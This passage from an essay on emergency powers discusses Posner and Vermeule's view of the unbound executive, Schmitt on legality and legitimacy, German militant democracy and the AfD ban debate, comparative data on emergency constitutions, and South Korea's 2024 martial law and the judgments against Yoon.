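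Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), compare the American government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They extend the argument to ordinary times in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). Healy quotes the book's opening in a review: "the legally constrained executive is now a historical curiosity".

### Why legislatures and courts come late

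Posner and Vermeule call the view they oppose Madisonian, after James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution. On that view, the executive may act in a crisis only after Congress has debated the matter and clearly authorised the action, or for a short time if Congress has not yet been able to meet. Posner and Vermeule think Congress cannot play this role. They rely less on *Political Theology* than on Schmitt's later writings about economic crises, in which he argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" because they make and apply general rules based on past experience, while a modern crisis needs quick decisions about particular people and firms.

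Legislators have little reason to prepare for a crisis before it comes, because nobody yet knows who will gain or lose from an emergency statute. The same uncertainty should make a fair statute easy to write. Schmitt pointed out that nobody can foresee every emergency, but even legislators who could would often not bother to act.

Once the crisis begins, a legislature has too many members and moves too slowly to manage it. Its members also know too little, since the experts disagree and some of the evidence may be secret. In normal times Congress can get its way by doing nothing, but a frightened public will not accept that. So the executive acts first, under whatever old statute it can find, and then asks Congress for new powers. Courts act even later because they have to wait for somebody to sue. By the time they rule, the measure has usually worked or failed.

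### September 2001 and September 2008

| Statute | What the executive wanted | What Congress refused or changed | What Congress granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, September 2001 | Power to "deter and pre-empt terrorism" in general | It limited the power to those behind the attacks and those who had helped them | Broad power to use force against al-Qaeda and related groups |
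| Patriot Act, October 2001 | Wider powers of search and surveillance | It cut some powers and set an expiry date for others | Most of the powers; it later made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, October 2008 | $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no review by any court | It added limited court review and oversight bodies, and released the money in stages | The full sum, with power to buy almost any kind of security |

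Posner and Vermeule say that the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. Congress changed all three proposals substantially, but each time the president ended up with far more power than before the crisis. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule 2008) compares the American terrorism statutes with a British one. After the London bombings of 2005, Parliament refused to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge but doubled the existing limit to 28 days.

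The force authorisation did not settle the main question of whether to treat members of al-Qaeda as criminals or as enemy fighters. George W. Bush treated them as enemy fighters, and Barack Obama later moved towards the criminal courts, both without a decision by Congress. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of any counterterrorism policy until 2004. Even when it later ruled for the Guantánamo prisoners, it gave them more legal process but did not order anyone's release.

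In 2008 the executive again began with an old statute, a 1932 law that allowed the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to lend to companies other than banks in an emergency. In September the Fed used it to offer $85 billion to AIG, a giant insurer close to collapse, in return for 79.9 per cent of its shares. Posner and Vermeule consider this a purchase in the form of a loan, and the statute authorised only loans. The Fed had already stretched its powers that March, when it rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns. Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* quotes the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker as saying that the Fed had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers".

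The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, then asked Congress for the $700 billion. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a revised bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points. The Senate quickly passed another version, with added tax breaks to win votes, and the House accepted it on 3 October. The Senate had pressed the House to act faster, whereas Madison's admirers expect it to slow hasty legislation.

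Within weeks the Treasury dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets and bought shares in banks instead. When the White House failed to get a bill to rescue the carmakers, the Treasury used the same money to rescue them, on the theory that a carmaker that offers credit is a "financial institution". Congress could have blocked the second half of the fund, but in January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 not to. Paulson, the Treasury secretary, sat on one of the new oversight boards.

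### Grey holes in administrative law

Vermeule's *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* applies the same thinking to the courts. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, unless they have "good cause" not to. It also lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to Vermeule, his argument is that judges in a crisis read such flexible standards so generously that they keep up only an appearance of review. Dyzenhaus wants to close these grey holes, but *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* calls that impracticable.

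Posner and Vermeule use the Treasury's plan to buy mortgage assets as an example of the difficulty. The market for the assets had collapsed, so a judge deciding whether the Treasury had paid too much would have had no market price to compare. If judges reviewed the deals strictly, banks would be afraid to sell in case a court reversed the sale, while lenient review would achieve little. Legislators could write tighter standards, but they don't know in advance what the executive will need to do, so they use vague ones.

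This is a good argument about prices but a much weaker one about detention, where a judge can ask what evidence the government has against a particular person and hear any secret evidence in private.

### Why weak legal limits need not mean tyranny

Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion do most of what lawyers expect the separation of powers to do. A president has to win votes, cares about his reputation and needs people to believe him about dangers they cannot assess themselves. He can gain their trust by doing things a badly motivated president would avoid, such as appointing members of the other party to his cabinet.

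Posner and Vermeule's best evidence is the contrast between Bush's conduct after the 2001 attacks and during the 2008 financial crisis. After the attacks, his administration claimed inherent constitutional powers and defied statutes on surveillance and torture. In 2008 it made no such claims and went to Congress for authority. More than 60 per cent of Americans considered Bush honest and trustworthy in July 2001, but only 40 per cent did by January 2007. The financial rescue also visibly took money from some Americans to help others, whereas the security measures hurt mostly foreigners. Posner and Vermeule argue that these political differences, not any difference in the law, explain why he was more cautious in 2008. They conclude that "politics, rather than law, will place limits" on the executive.

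One weakness of political checks is that foreigners cannot vote. A president may lose no support by detaining people whom most voters fear or dislike, and those people most need a court.

In a blog post about the book, Vermeule (2011) gives a separate reason for thinking that the United States will not become authoritarian as Weimar Germany did. He cites research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, who found that no democracy had become authoritarian once its income per person exceeded about $6,000 in 1995 dollars. Weimar Germany was below that level, and the United States is far above it. But the finding doesn't show that wealth protects a democracy without the help of law, since rich democracies usually also have independent courts and a free press.

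Posner and Vermeule say they do not need Schmitt's more abstract jurisprudence. They keep the weak claim, that law must leave someone discretion, and add the empirical claim that the executive will nearly always be the one who holds it. They drop the strong claim that the decision on the exception stands above the law and is its foundation. In their account, the president gets most of his emergency powers from Congress, and voters can remove him.

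### How political checks depend on law

Scheuerman objects that Posner and Vermeule repeat one of Schmitt's mistakes by treating law and politics as separate. Elections restrain a president only if they are free, and a large body of constitutional law keeps them free. When the House refuses to raise the limit on government borrowing, or a minority of senators blocks a bill by filibuster, they are using powers that legal rules give them for political ends. Scheuerman agrees that some traditional legal limits have decayed, but he thinks that elections would become a sham if the rest disappeared.

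Law also helps voters and politicians restrain the executive. Voters cannot punish an abuse they never hear about, and they often hear about it because a statute required a report, an inspector investigated or a court ordered the release of documents. A journalist or an opposition politician who finds the one damaging page in a report can tell everyone else, though Posner and Vermeule dismiss the reports that emergency statutes require as huge documents "that few people ever read". A court ruling can also help the president's opponents act together, since people who disagree about his policies may agree that he should obey the court. Posner and Vermeule themselves say that the executive's proposal tends to win in a crisis because everyone can rally around it, and people can rally around a judgment against the executive in the same way.

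In *Law and the President*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, Pildes (2012) challenges their claim that law fails to limit presidents even in quiet times. He argues that a president who cares only about consequences still has good reason to obey the law, because the public more readily trusts a president it believes is acting lawfully. Posner and Vermeule can answer that the public's reaction, not the law, restrains the president. But if people react that way because the president broke the law, the law is part of the restraint.

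The 2008 rescue is a harder case for Posner and Vermeule than they admit. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, another review of the book, opens with a White House meeting on 25 September, at which Paulson went down on one knee and begged Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, not to withdraw her party's support for the bill. He needed that support because the Treasury could not lawfully spend $700 billion without a statute. When the House voted no, the administration went back to Congress instead of spending the money anyway.

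Posner and Vermeule answer that Congress had no real choice and soon gave way. That is largely true, but it shows only that Congress was under pressure, not that its consent was a formality. They say their view would have been wrong if Congress had rejected the rescue outright or managed the purchases through its own committees. Their view passes these tests too easily, because a legislature could impose many effective limits without doing either.

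They offer a similar test for security, saying that a statute restricting the president's power in future emergencies would have refuted them. In 2005 Congress came close to passing one when it banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners over the White House's objections, although the same act restricted the Guantánamo prisoners' access to the courts.

Critics also deny that judges have to defer. A review in the Claremont Review of Books argues that grey holes help the courts more than the president, since judges can increase their scrutiny whenever they like. The British judges who ruled against detention without trial in 2004 did so during the official emergency. A preliminary look in Law & Liberty at agencies' use of the "good cause" exemption found a pattern at odds with the picture of a Schmittian emergency state. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges usually regain their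 courage only after public fear has subsided. The Guantánamo rulings fit this, but even late rulings matter to people who are still imprisoned.

### American presidential power in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term has provided evidence for both sides. *Trump's Constitutional Dictatorship* (Danner, 2026) reviews Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan's inside account of the administration. It portrays a president who has a vast appetite for power but repeatedly backs down when the consequences become too severe, which is roughly how Posner and Vermeule expect a president to behave. In *the executive unbound trump ed*, a blog post from Trump's first term, Posner had denied that his book with Vermeule gave presidents unlimited power, and added that it had allowed for the possibility of an unwanted president.

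The tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 fit their account, in which presidents rely on old statutes and courts rule late. Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?* describes how he issued a series of directives under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Congress had passed to restrict presidents. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act did not authorise tariffs, after the government had been collecting them for about a year. But the judges did not defer to the president, even though he had declared an emergency.

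Judges have helped enlarge presidential power as well as limit it. Harvard Law Review's *President Trump in the Era of Exclusive Powers* (2025) argues that the administration has acted on the Supreme Court's suggestion that Congress cannot regulate the president's control over how the law is carried out. If so, the president was freed partly by legal doctrine, which later judges could change. The legal scholar Aziz Huq is less hopeful about judges. In *Trump Is Canceling the Rule of Law* (2025), he accuses the president's allies in Congress and on the Supreme Court of sharing his contempt for the rule of law.

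Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In* reports that courts ruled against Trump's orders punishing law firms and his funding freezes at universities. It also reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, was left with too few members to decide cases after Trump removed one member in February 2025 and another's term ended the same month. The board could not rule on challenges to the administration's dismissals of civil servants until the Senate confirmed a new member in October. Voters could still object to the dismissals during those months, but they had no board rulings on which ones were illegal.

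## Legality, legitimacy and militant democracy

Voters can remove a government only if it holds another free election, and a party that has won power legally may decide not to. Schmitt examined this danger in *Legality and Legitimacy* in the summer of 1932, as the Nazis were becoming the largest party in the Reichstag. He distinguished legality, conformity with enacted law and procedure, from legitimacy, the rightfulness that makes a political order deserve obedience. He thought parliamentary states had come to rely on legality alone, so people were supposed to obey a statute because a majority had passed it in the correct form, whatever it contained.

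### The equal chance

A party with 49 per cent of the seats has to obey laws made by a party with 51. Schmitt argued that the minority has a reason to obey only if it has an equal chance of winning the next majority, because without that chance majority rule is just one group ruling another. But the majority can legally remove the chance, for example by rewriting the election law or closing the opposition's newspapers. Schmitt compared such a party to someone who enters by a door, locks it from the inside and treats anybody who kicks at it as a criminal.

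Even a party that lets its rivals compete legally for power gains an advantage from holding office. Its officials decide what vague terms such as "public order" mean in practice. Where the law is unclear, people presume that the officials acted lawfully. Their orders also take effect at once, even if a court later finds them illegal. If a minister bans the opposition's rallies a week before an election, a court may not rule against the ban until a year later, when the election is over.

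Schmitt thought that the equal chance could work only among parties that trusted one another to preserve it. In an extract from the book on Goodreads, he writes that "any serious doubt about the loyalty of all participants" makes the principle impossible to apply. A disloyal party that is allowed to compete may win and then deny its rivals the same chance, but a government that excludes such a party is choosing which of its rivals may challenge it.

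This is a real dilemma, but Schmitt exaggerated it. France and Italy went on holding free elections after 1945 with large Communist parties whose loyalty many other politicians doubted. The dilemma is also less severe if a body other than the government decides who is disloyal. A judge is needed because both sides can invoke the principle of the equal chance. In the Prussian case of October 1932, Schmitt used it to defend the Reich, and Arnold Brecht, speaking for Prussia, interpreted it the other way.

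### Amending a constitution and abolishing it

A party in power could also use the Weimar constitution's own rules to shut out its rivals, because a two-thirds majority could amend it. Gerhard Anschütz, the constitution's leading commentator, held that such a majority could change any part of it. Schmitt objected that this made the constitution neutral about its own destruction.

Schmitt had set out an alternative in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). He argued that a constitution in the strict sense is the people's basic decision about what kind of state to have, such as a democratic republic, and that the individual articles carry out that decision. On this view, parliament may amend the articles, but it cannot use that power to reverse the basic decision, because the power comes from that decision.

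The argument is sound but incomplete, because someone must determine which articles express the basic decision. In 1932 Schmitt wanted to save the second part of the constitution, which covered matters such as property, family and religion, at the expense of the parliamentary procedures in the first part. He wanted a president with popular backing, not a court, to do this. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, and Schmitt welcomed it even though, by his own theory, the Reichstag had no power to pass it.

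### Loewenstein's militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a Jewish lawyer from Munich who had emigrated to the United States, gave a liberal answer in his 1937 article "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights". He regarded fascism less as a set of beliefs than as a technique for winning power, which worked because democracies let their enemies use free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament against them. He surveyed European states that had passed laws against this technique, including bans on party militias, political uniforms and subversive parties, and urged other democracies to do the same in good time.

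A militant democracy passes laws in advance to restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Schmitt's sovereign names the domestic enemy during a crisis, whereas Loewenstein wanted democratic majorities, while they still existed, to set general prohibitions that applied to everyone.

In *Democratising militant democracy?*, Nitzschner points to the idea's troubled history. Loewenstein himself was willing to let governments suspend basic rights temporarily, and he wrote more about determined leadership than about courts. Estonia shows the risk of this approach. In 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared a state of emergency to stop a far-right movement that was expected to do well in the coming elections. He then postponed the elections and governed for years without a working parliament.

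### What the Basic Law provides

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, gave most of these decisions to a new Federal Constitutional Court. Four provisions matter most.

| Provision | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | Takes freedoms such as those of speech, the press and assembly from a person who abuses them to fight the free democratic basic order | The Constitutional Court, if the federal parliament (Bundestag), the federal government or a state government applies |
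| Article 20(4) | Gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available | The person who resists, and possibly a court afterwards |
| Article 21 | Excludes a party that aims to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the state's existence | The Constitutional Court, normally if the Bundestag, the chamber of the states (Bundesrat) or the federal government applies |
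| Article 79(3) | Forbids amendments that affect human dignity, democracy, the federal structure and some other basic principles | Parliament when it drafts an amendment, and the Constitutional Court if somebody challenges it |

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law contains a distinction like Schmitt's. It binds parliament but not the people's constituent power, since Article 146 leaves Germans free to adopt a new constitution. Nobody has ever lost a freedom under Article 18, although governments have applied to the Federal Constitutional Court four times.

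Parliament added the right to resist, Article 20(4), in 1968, together with new emergency powers. The right resembles Locke's appeal to Heaven, except that a court may later have to decide whether the resistance was lawful. No procedure could govern the decision to resist beforehand, because the right exists only once the procedures have failed. This is another instance of the weak claim that law must leave someone discretion, but here ordinary citizens hold that discretion and use it at their own risk.

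Article 21 protects parties as well as restricting them. Koch (2026) explains in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* that only the Constitutional Court can declare a party unconstitutional, so other authorities have to treat it as lawful until the Court does so. Six of the eight judges who hear the case must agree to a ban.

### The tests in 1952, 1956 and 2017

The court has banned two parties in 75 years, both in the 1950s, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). In 1952 it banned the Socialist Reich Party, which former Nazis had founded and which had won 11 per cent in a state election the year before. The judges first had to define the free democratic basic order, in which they included human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts, and equal chances for all parties, including the right to form an opposition. The ruling thus made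 the equal chance part of what the law protects. The judges inferred the party's aims from its leaders' records, its top-down organisation and its supporters' conduct, and concluded that it resembled the Nazi party.

The case against the Communist Party took almost five years and ended in a ban in 1956. The judges held that a party may reject the basic principles of the constitution, and becomes unconstitutional only when it takes an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards them. Such a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success. The Communists had won only 2.2 per cent of the vote at the previous federal election.

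The far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) survived two attempts to ban it. The first collapsed in 2003 because the state had paid informers in the party's leadership, and some of the judges thought this made a fair trial impossible. In 2017 the court found that the NPD did want to abolish the free democratic basic order, which the judges now reduced to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The party wanted a state for an ethnically defined people, which denied the dignity of everyone else. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament, and the judges refused the ban because they saw no concrete and weighty signs that it could succeed. They expressly abandoned the 1956 view that a party's chances of success did not matter. Parliament then changed Article 21 so that the court could cut off public funding to such a party, which it did in 2024.

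The 2017 test makes it harder to ban a party merely for its opinions, but it also means that by the time a party is strong enough to be banned, banning it may deprive millions of voters of the party they chose.

### The dispute over the AfD

That problem now arises with Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party in the Bundestag. On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency reclassified the party from a suspected to a confirmed case of right-wing extremism. According to Verwaltungsgericht Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the agency's main ground was that an ethnic idea of the German people prevailed in the party and led to constant agitation against migrants and Muslims.

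The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 a court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the higher classification until the court rules on the main case. Shelton and Hallam (2026), in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*, report that the judges found evidence of potentially unconstitutional demands, such as a ban on minarets, but not enough to show that these positions dominated the party as a whole. The agency may still monitor the AfD as a suspected case.

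The party has done worse in state courts. In June a court in Hanover refused to suspend a stricter classification of its Lower Saxony branch, which according to Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen (2026) allowed more intrusive surveillance. A higher court in Lüneburg upheld that decision because it found sufficient evidence of a racist idea of the people, as MiGAZIN's *AfD Niedersachsen* (2026) reports. Bavaria's highest administrative court, the BayVGH, refused to hear an appeal against surveillance of the party in that state. None of these rulings decides whether the Constitutional Court could ban the party, because, as Koch points out, the law sets a higher standard for a ban than for surveillance.

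Politicians disagree about whether to apply for a ban on the AfD. In August, n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported that at least 1,051 lawyers had called for an immediate application. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* records that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and Baden-Württemberg's premier, Cem Özdemir, want proceedings centred on four eastern branches of the party. Chancellor Friedrich Merz is sceptical because the legal hurdles are high. Hesse's premier, Boris Rhein, would rather defeat the party politically, and warns that a case could take years and still fail.

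The argument became more urgent after the election in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September. According to Kissmann's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026), the AfD's branch there, which the state's intelligence agency has classified as extremist since 2023, came within three votes of a majority in the state parliament, and the deputies will vote on 8 December on whether Ulrich Siegmund becomes the party's first state premier.

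Knauth (2026) reports in *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* that the federal and state interior ministers ended a conference on 4 December without agreeing on any further steps. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) describes a renewed call for a joint working group on an AfD ban before the state premiers meet on 10 December. By 6 December nobody entitled to apply for a ban had done so.

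### Is naming democracy's enemies an arbitrary decision?

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), argue that a militant democracy cannot avoid the kind of decision that Schmitt described. Democrats settle disputes by procedures in which everyone may take part. They cannot use these procedures to decide who may take part, because they would first have to know who could vote on that question. Somebody therefore has to exclude democracy's enemies without democratic authority. Somebody also has to apply the definition of an enemy, and can stretch it to cover more and more opponents, so a law meant to stop authoritarians may help them instead.

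Kelsen had also rejected such measures in 1932, arguing that democrats should not use undemocratic means to save democracy. *Democratic equality and militant democracy* puts the objection in terms of political equality, which a state violates when it restricts some citizens' right to participate. *Citizens as Militant Democrats* discusses the related charge that militant democracy is elitist because those at the top impose it on everyone else.

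In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the American political theorist Alexander Kirshner replies that even antidemocrats have a right to participate. The state may restrict them only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, and it must treat the restriction as a real loss and be ready to let them back in. Officials therefore have to ask what a party is doing to others, which they can investigate, instead of whether it is an enemy. By this standard, the ban on the Communists looks unjustified and the 2017 decision not to ban the NPD looks right. Kirshner's standard answers the charge of arbitrariness only if the body that applies it has to give reasons and can rule against the government.

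German courts use judgment, but they use it under rules. The Bundesrat lost the NPD case because the party was too weak, which anyone could check, and the intelligence agency lost in Cologne for lack of proof. If naming the enemy were purely an act of will, it is hard to see why either would have lost.

Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman are right that no vote can settle who may take part in it. But this is true of every democracy, including Kelsen's, since no electorate ever voted itself into existence. A constitution therefore begins with a decision that no earlier vote authorised, but it does not follow that every later ban is equally unauthorised.

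Their prediction of abuse is a separate, empirical claim. *Neo-militant Democracy and (Un)fulfilled Destination of Consolidated Democracies?* compares the six founding members of the European Union in the years after the financial crisis and rejects the pair's hypothesis. But these are established democracies with independent courts, where abuse is less likely. It can still happen elsewhere, as it did in Estonia in 1934.

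The objection is strongest for the decision to apply for a ban, in which the Constitutional Court is not involved. The bodies that may apply consist largely of the party's rivals, and the court's case law leaves the choice to their political discretion. Koch argues instead that they may not wait indefinitely if a party is unconstitutional and might succeed, so in principle they have to apply. His view would make it harder to spare an extremist party because it is useful or to prosecute one because it is inconvenient.

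Officials can also restrict a party that nobody has banned. Correctiv reports that Brandenburg has forbidden AfD advertising material in schools because the intelligence agency classifies the state branch as extremist. *Ex-Verfassungsrichter warnt vor kleinem Parteiverbot der AfD* (2026) reports that Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, sees a danger of a "small party ban" in the exclusion of AfD candidates from elections for mayor and district administrator in Lower Saxony. Such restrictions give officeholders the kind of advantage Schmitt described, since an excluded candidate who wins in court after election day has still missed the election.

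### Is Schmitt an ancestor of militant democracy?

The political theorist Benjamin Schupmann argued in *Carl Schmitt's State and Constitutional Theory* (2017) that Schmitt's late Weimar writings contain an early theory of militant democracy. On his reading, Schmitt wanted to stop a legal revolution by barring any majority from changing the constitution's basic commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Schupmann among the sympathetic readers who separate Schmitt's Weimar work from his Nazism. Dyzenhaus and Scheuerman reject that separation.

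Schupmann has a good case on constitutional amendment. Schmitt saw in 1932 that a constitution open to every change could be abolished by its own rules, and Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids much of what his theory would have forbidden. But the article could have had other sources. Norway's constitution of 1814 already ruled out amendments that contradicted its principles, and France put its republican form of government beyond amendment in 1884.

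Schmitt relied on the president to decide, whereas the Basic Law requires a court to hear the accused party before anyone can ban it. Loewenstein did not regard Schmitt as an ally, and recommended his arrest in 1945 while advising the American military government.

Militant democracy can also be defended without relying on Schmitt. In *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, Schupmann draws on the American philosopher John Rawls to explain why it can be democratic to prevent a majority from changing parts of a constitution.

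## Can a constitution control who declares an emergency?

Making parts of a constitution unamendable does little good if a president can suspend them by declaring an emergency. Schmitt thought that in extreme danger somebody would set aside the constitution's limits, including any rule about who may declare an emergency. Kelsen, Heller and Dyzenhaus hold that such a rule can bind a government, as long as another body can review the declaration and people obey that body's decision. Posner and Vermeule expect presidents to restrain themselves when voters and parties force them to, whatever the constitution provides.

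These predictions need different evidence. Schmitt predicts what must happen, so a single clear case of limits holding in extreme danger would count heavily against him. The lawyers say only that limits can hold, so one success supports them even if limits fail in another case. Posner and Vermeule make a claim about causes, so to test it we have to know why a president backed down as well as whether he did.

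### What constitutions provide

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done the broadest comparative work on emergency provisions. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), they report that about 90 per cent of constitutions now contain them. Austria is the only country that has abolished its provisions without later adopting new ones.

| What the constitution provides | Earlier share | Later share |
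|---|---|---|
| The head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| The legislature has the power to declare one | 4.2% (1979) | 10% (2010) |
| Somebody else must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| The emergency has a time limit, and the legislature controls extensions | just under 19% (1979) | 35.9% (2017) |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during the emergency | 3.9% (1979) | 15% (2017) |

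Drafters have given single leaders more power but also added more checks. A ban on dissolving the legislature would have closed the loophole Hindenburg used in Weimar Germany, but no emergency provisions adopted before 1950 included one, and most still don't.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also scored 351 current and former constitutions on an index from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for no effective limits. Half the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and half measures what it can do afterwards, such as suspending rights or censoring the press. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so the wording of an emergency clause is a poor guide to the kind of government that will use it.

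The index covers only the text of constitutions. It leaves out statutes, which grant most American emergency powers, and unwritten conventions. Bjørnskov and Voigt also knew of no dataset showing how judicial review of emergency measures has changed over time, although court review was the safeguard Kelsen cared about most.

### How often governments break the rules

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and identified 115, about one in seven, as unlawful. A 2024 chapter with the same title lists three ways a government can break the rules: declaring an emergency unlawfully, exceeding its powers during one, or prolonging it past the legal limit. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones, and breaches were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

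Six out of seven emergencies were lawful, which gives the legal reply some support, but many of them probably did little to test the law. A government that declares an emergency after a flood usually has no reason to exceed its powers. Some constitutions also allow so much that a government could do great harm without breaching them. Schmitt would predict the higher rate of breaches after political turmoil, but so would anyone who thinks politicians abuse emergencies to stay in office.

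Adding procedural requirements does not reliably prevent unconstitutional emergencies. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, they also found more breaches in countries with two legislative chambers, in countries in recession, and where the constitution listed more grounds for an emergency. Governments may be tempted to bypass an extra requirement, or a longer procedure may give them more chances to make a mistake.

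Even the contrast between democracies and autocracies does not always hold. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a better rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them.

Lawful emergencies can be dangerous too. *Autocratization by Decree*, which covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of that difference may arise because democracies already in trouble declare more emergencies.

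### Suspending the law and preparing by law

Most of these emergencies were not exceptions in Schmitt's sense, because governments used powers that the law already gave them. In *Sind wir auf dem Weg in ein Zeitalter der Ausnahmezustände?*, Brodocz, Schölzel and Suntrup (2023) asked several scholars whether recent crises counted as exceptions. Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff, who have studied the history of American emergency government, distinguished suspending the law from using powers that a legislature has granted in advance. American officials built up these powers in the mid-twentieth century, while democracies elsewhere were collapsing. They could not foresee everything a president might have to do, but they wanted to equip him well enough that he would not need to suspend the constitution.

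Collier and Lakoff classify the detention of terrorism suspects without trial after 2001 as a Schmittian exception because, in their view, the president took an authority that no statute had given him. They do not classify central banks' actions in 2008 this way, because those actions rested on established legal powers. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, since the Federal Reserve stretched its statute a long way to rescue AIG. But even when officials stretch a statute, judges and legislators can still use it to hold them to account.

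The German jurist Tristan Barczak makes a similar distinction but is more worried by it. He says that a real exception must be unforeseeable and able to shake the foundations of state and society, and that the debt crisis, terrorism and the pandemic do not qualify. States have nevertheless responded to them with measures meant for a state of exception, such as curfews and preventive detention. Barczak calls this an "anticipated" state of exception.

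Collier and Lakoff's history is evidence against Schmitt because it describes legislators who granted broad powers in advance and limited them at the same time. Barczak argues that once the powers exist, a government may use them against problems that ordinary law could handle. William Scheuerman, who also took part in the survey, thinks this risk is greatest in presidential systems, where a president may declare an emergency to bypass a legislature that opposes him.

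### South Korea's martial law of 3 December 2024

South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly. The opposition had blocked his bills, moved to cut his budget and filed 22 impeachment motions against officials. The constitution allowed him to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. He first had to consult the cabinet, and he had to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demanded it.

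Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television. He had called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before, but several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. A decree then banned the activities of the Assembly and the political parties.

Soldiers landed at the Assembly in helicopters, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Police sealed off the grounds, so some members had to climb over the wall. Other troops entered the offices of the National Election Commission without a warrant. The defence minister had an intelligence commander trace 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders, so they could be arrested if necessary.

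Citizens and lawmakers barricaded the entrances. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the Assembly voted within two and a half hours of the declaration to demand an end to martial law. All 190 members present voted in favour, including 18 from Yoon's party. The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away, but a second succeeded a week later and suspended him from office. In January the presidential guard resisted investigators who came to detain him. USALI's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* records that the investigators arrested him on 19 January on a judge's warrant, and that the Constitutional Court held eleven hearings on his impeachment.

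On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove President Yoon. In the verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, they held that a court can review a declaration of martial law even though it is a highly political decision. They examined whether there had been an emergency and found none. The Assembly's bills had not taken effect, the previous budget was still in force, and Yoon could have responded to the Assembly by ordinary constitutional means. He said he had only wanted to warn the public, but the judges held that the law did not allow martial law for that purpose. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that the presidential office lowered its flag twenty minutes later.

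### The criminal judgments

In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges convicted him because he had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, since that might deter a president from acting against a real threat. The prosecution has asked for the death penalty on appeal. The ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)* (홍 and 이, 2026).

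In July 2026 the Supreme Court made final a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon, in a case covering his treatment of the cabinet, the falsified proclamation of martial law and the use of his guards to resist arrest. On 4 December an appeals court cut his 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea to 23 years. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the judges found that he had approved the flights to provoke the North into an attack he could use to justify martial law.

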